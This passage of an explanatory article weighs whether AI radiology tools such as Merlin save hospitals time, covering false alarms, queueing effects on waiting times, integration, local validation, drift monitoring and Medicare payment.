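Merlin's phenotype codes and five-year risk scores are the outputs that might spare a patient a later test. Neither is accurate enough to replace a diagnostic test, so a doctor would usually order one to confirm the result.

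Stanford's cleared bone-density tool is an example of how such tools tend to add work for hospitals. If 200 of 1,000 scanned adults had low bone density and the tool did as well as in its main test, it would flag 162 of them and 173 others. That could lead to 335 extra bone-density tests. Many of those patients might benefit from earlier diagnosis, and some might avoid a fracture years later, but the hospital would have to do the extra work first, and assessments would not be faster.

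### How a saving disappears

If a draft report cuts dictation by 3 minutes but takes the radiologist 3 minutes to check, it saves no time.

If checking takes only 2 minutes, but the hospital also turns on ten screening outputs that each wrongly flag 5% of scans, every 100 scans will produce 50 false alarms. A radiologist can dismiss most of them in a minute each, but one in 20 leads to another 20-minute scan.

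| For every 100 scans | Change in radiologists' time |
|---|---|
| Less dictation | −300 minutes |
| Checking the drafts | +200 minutes |
| Dismissing 50 false alarms | +50 minutes |
| Reading 2.5 follow-up scans | +50 minutes |
| Total | 0 |

This leaves out the time of the patients, the scanner staff and the doctors who order the follow-up.

The studies above measured the total time to write a report, so their savings already account for checking the draft, but not for follow-up scans. In the example, false alarms and follow-up add one minute per scan, which would cancel the half-minute that *Astra* saved mid-level radiologists on abdominal CT. If Merlin saved the 5.7 minutes reported at Northwestern, most of the saving would remain. A hospital could also use the drafts without the screening outputs.

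### Why a minute can matter

Small time savings can be very valuable when radiologists are scarce. Saving 5.7 minutes on each of the roughly 30 million abdominal scans done in the United States each year would free about 2.9 million hours, the work of some 1,400 full-time radiologists. Saving half a minute per scan would free the equivalent of about 125 radiologists.

The effect on waiting times can be much larger than the effect on workload. In the simplest queueing model, with one radiologist and random arrivals and reading times, the average wait before reading starts is

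$$W = \frac{\rho s}{1-\rho}$$

where *s* is the average reading time and ρ is the share of the radiologist's time spent reading. If *s* is 20 minutes and the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 380 minutes. Cutting the reading time to 19 minutes lowers ρ to about 0.90 and the wait to 176 minutes. A 5% saving more than halves the wait.

By the same formula, if checking and false alarms raise the reading time to 21 minutes, the radiologist is busy 99.75% of the time and the average wait rises to nearly six days. A real department would call in help long before then. Still, saving or adding even a minute per scan matters most in an overstretched department, so it should time its own radiologists before it relies on a vendor's average.

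### What the hospital has to supply

Even after FDA clearance, someone would still have to connect Merlin to the hospital's systems. That means selecting the right series from each examination, converting it to a format the model accepts, and putting the result where the radiologist is already working. At Northwestern, the draft appeared inside the normal reporting software. Having to open a separate window and log in could easily cancel out a one-minute saving.

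Installation took about a month at the Beijing hospitals, and the software needed another three months to run smoothly. The American health system in the lung-clot study took almost three years to introduce its tool at eight sites.

The hospital also has to test the product on its own patients. Slides on the FDA's website state that "pre-market testing is not enough" and recommend validation at each site, followed by monitoring based on the level of risk. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives practical advice on these steps on behalf of five radiology societies.

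A tool's performance can drift when a hospital buys a scanner, changes a protocol or starts treating different patients. Counting alarms is a simple first check. If an aneurysm tool normally raises 15 alarms a week, the count will usually vary by chance between about 7 and 23, so a week with 35 needs an explanation. A gradual rise in missed aneurysms is harder to spot, because a missed case produces no alarm. The hospital would have to regularly compare the tool's output with signed reports and later diagnoses.

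*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, recommends that radiology departments do this monitoring with staff from medical physics, clinical engineering, IT and information governance. The guidance treats the manufacturer's own surveillance duties separately. A small hospital may struggle to find people for this work, and any estimate of time saved should account for the hours they spend on it.

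Somebody must also be responsible for unexpected findings. Merlin might flag a high risk of diabetes on a scan for kidney stones, but the radiologist may never meet the patient, and the emergency doctor who ordered the scan may never see them again. Before the hospital turns on that output, it should decide who reviews the result, who tells the patient and who arranges a blood test.

Adoption of a drafting tool may depend on payment. Medicare generally pays a set fee for interpreting a scan, however long it takes, and pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays. It can make temporary extra payments for some new technologies, but few AI devices have had separate payment of any kind. A drafting tool would therefore usually have to save enough of radiologists' time to cover its cost. If that time costs $300 an hour, saving 5.7 minutes is worth $28.50 per scan and saving half a minute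 is worth $2.50, before subtracting the costs of the licence, computing and monitoring.
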